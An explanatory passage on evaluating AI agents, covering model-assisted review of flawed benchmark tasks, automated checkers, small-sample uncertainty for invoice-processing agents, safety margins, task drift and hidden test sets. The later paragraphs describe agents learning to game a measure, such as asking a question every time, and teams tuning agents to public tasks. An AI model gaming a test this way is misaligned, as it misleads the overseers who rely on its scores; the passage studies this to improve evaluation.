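Expert reviewers are expensive, and language models can do only some of their work. In the airline study, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 flawed tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and wrongly flagged nine. People who checked only the tasks one model flagged would have had about a third less to read and missed one or two flawed tasks. Programs can do better where experts have written down the correct actions in advance. Patel and colleagues cite a checker for the Gaia2 benchmark that was compared with 450 human labels. Of the runs it accepted, 99% were correct, and it accepted 95% of the correct runs. This approach moves much of the experts' work to the start, so it saves effort only if the company reuses the cases.

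Samples from one company's work are usually small. With 200 invoices, the 95% interval for the share with gaps runs from about 15% to 26%. If errors cost $5, H overtakes F when the share passes 24%, so the sample can't show which agent is better. H missed 8 out of 40 gaps, and the interval for that rate is even wider, from 9% to 36%. Running the same invoices again would reduce the effect of an agent's inconsistency but wouldn't make the sample larger. Chatrath and colleagues rightly don't count repeated runs as new cases.

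Some evidence supports their five-point safety margin as a remedy. Across the targets they tried, 95% of thresholds chosen with the margin qualified on new cases, compared with 46% without it. But the margin requires more human review. GLM-5.2 failed at the 76% target even with the margin, and a margin large enough for it to qualify would have raised its share of reviewed cases from 10.9% to 32%.

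Tasks also go out of date. Kirgis and colleagues report that more than half of the tasks in one popular test of web agents changed in some way within a year. A new tax rule or a change of approval limits would similarly change invoice tasks. Chatrath and colleagues give rules for how much work to repeat after a change. If only the target or the cost of review changes, the company can recalculate from saved runs. If the definition of success changes, it can rescore those runs, provided they contain the necessary evidence. If the agent, its tools or the mix of cases changes, it has to run the test again. Chatrath and colleagues leave open how a company would notice that its mix of cases has drifted.

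Finally, developers may train agents to do well on the new measure. If most test invoices had gaps, an agent could learn to ask a question every time. Trinh and colleagues couldn't rule out that habit in their training experiment. If the test keeps the complete invoices and penalizes questions, unnecessary questions would lower the agent's score. An agent could still learn the test's particular penalties, so the company should vary them.

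The AssetOpsBench competition used hidden test cases, the most familiar protection. In the planning track, average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden tasks than on the public ones. Some of that drop may come from teams tuning their agents to the public tasks, but the hidden tasks may also have been harder. Rewording the tasks could help separate the two explanations, but Patel and colleagues have only proposed this so far.
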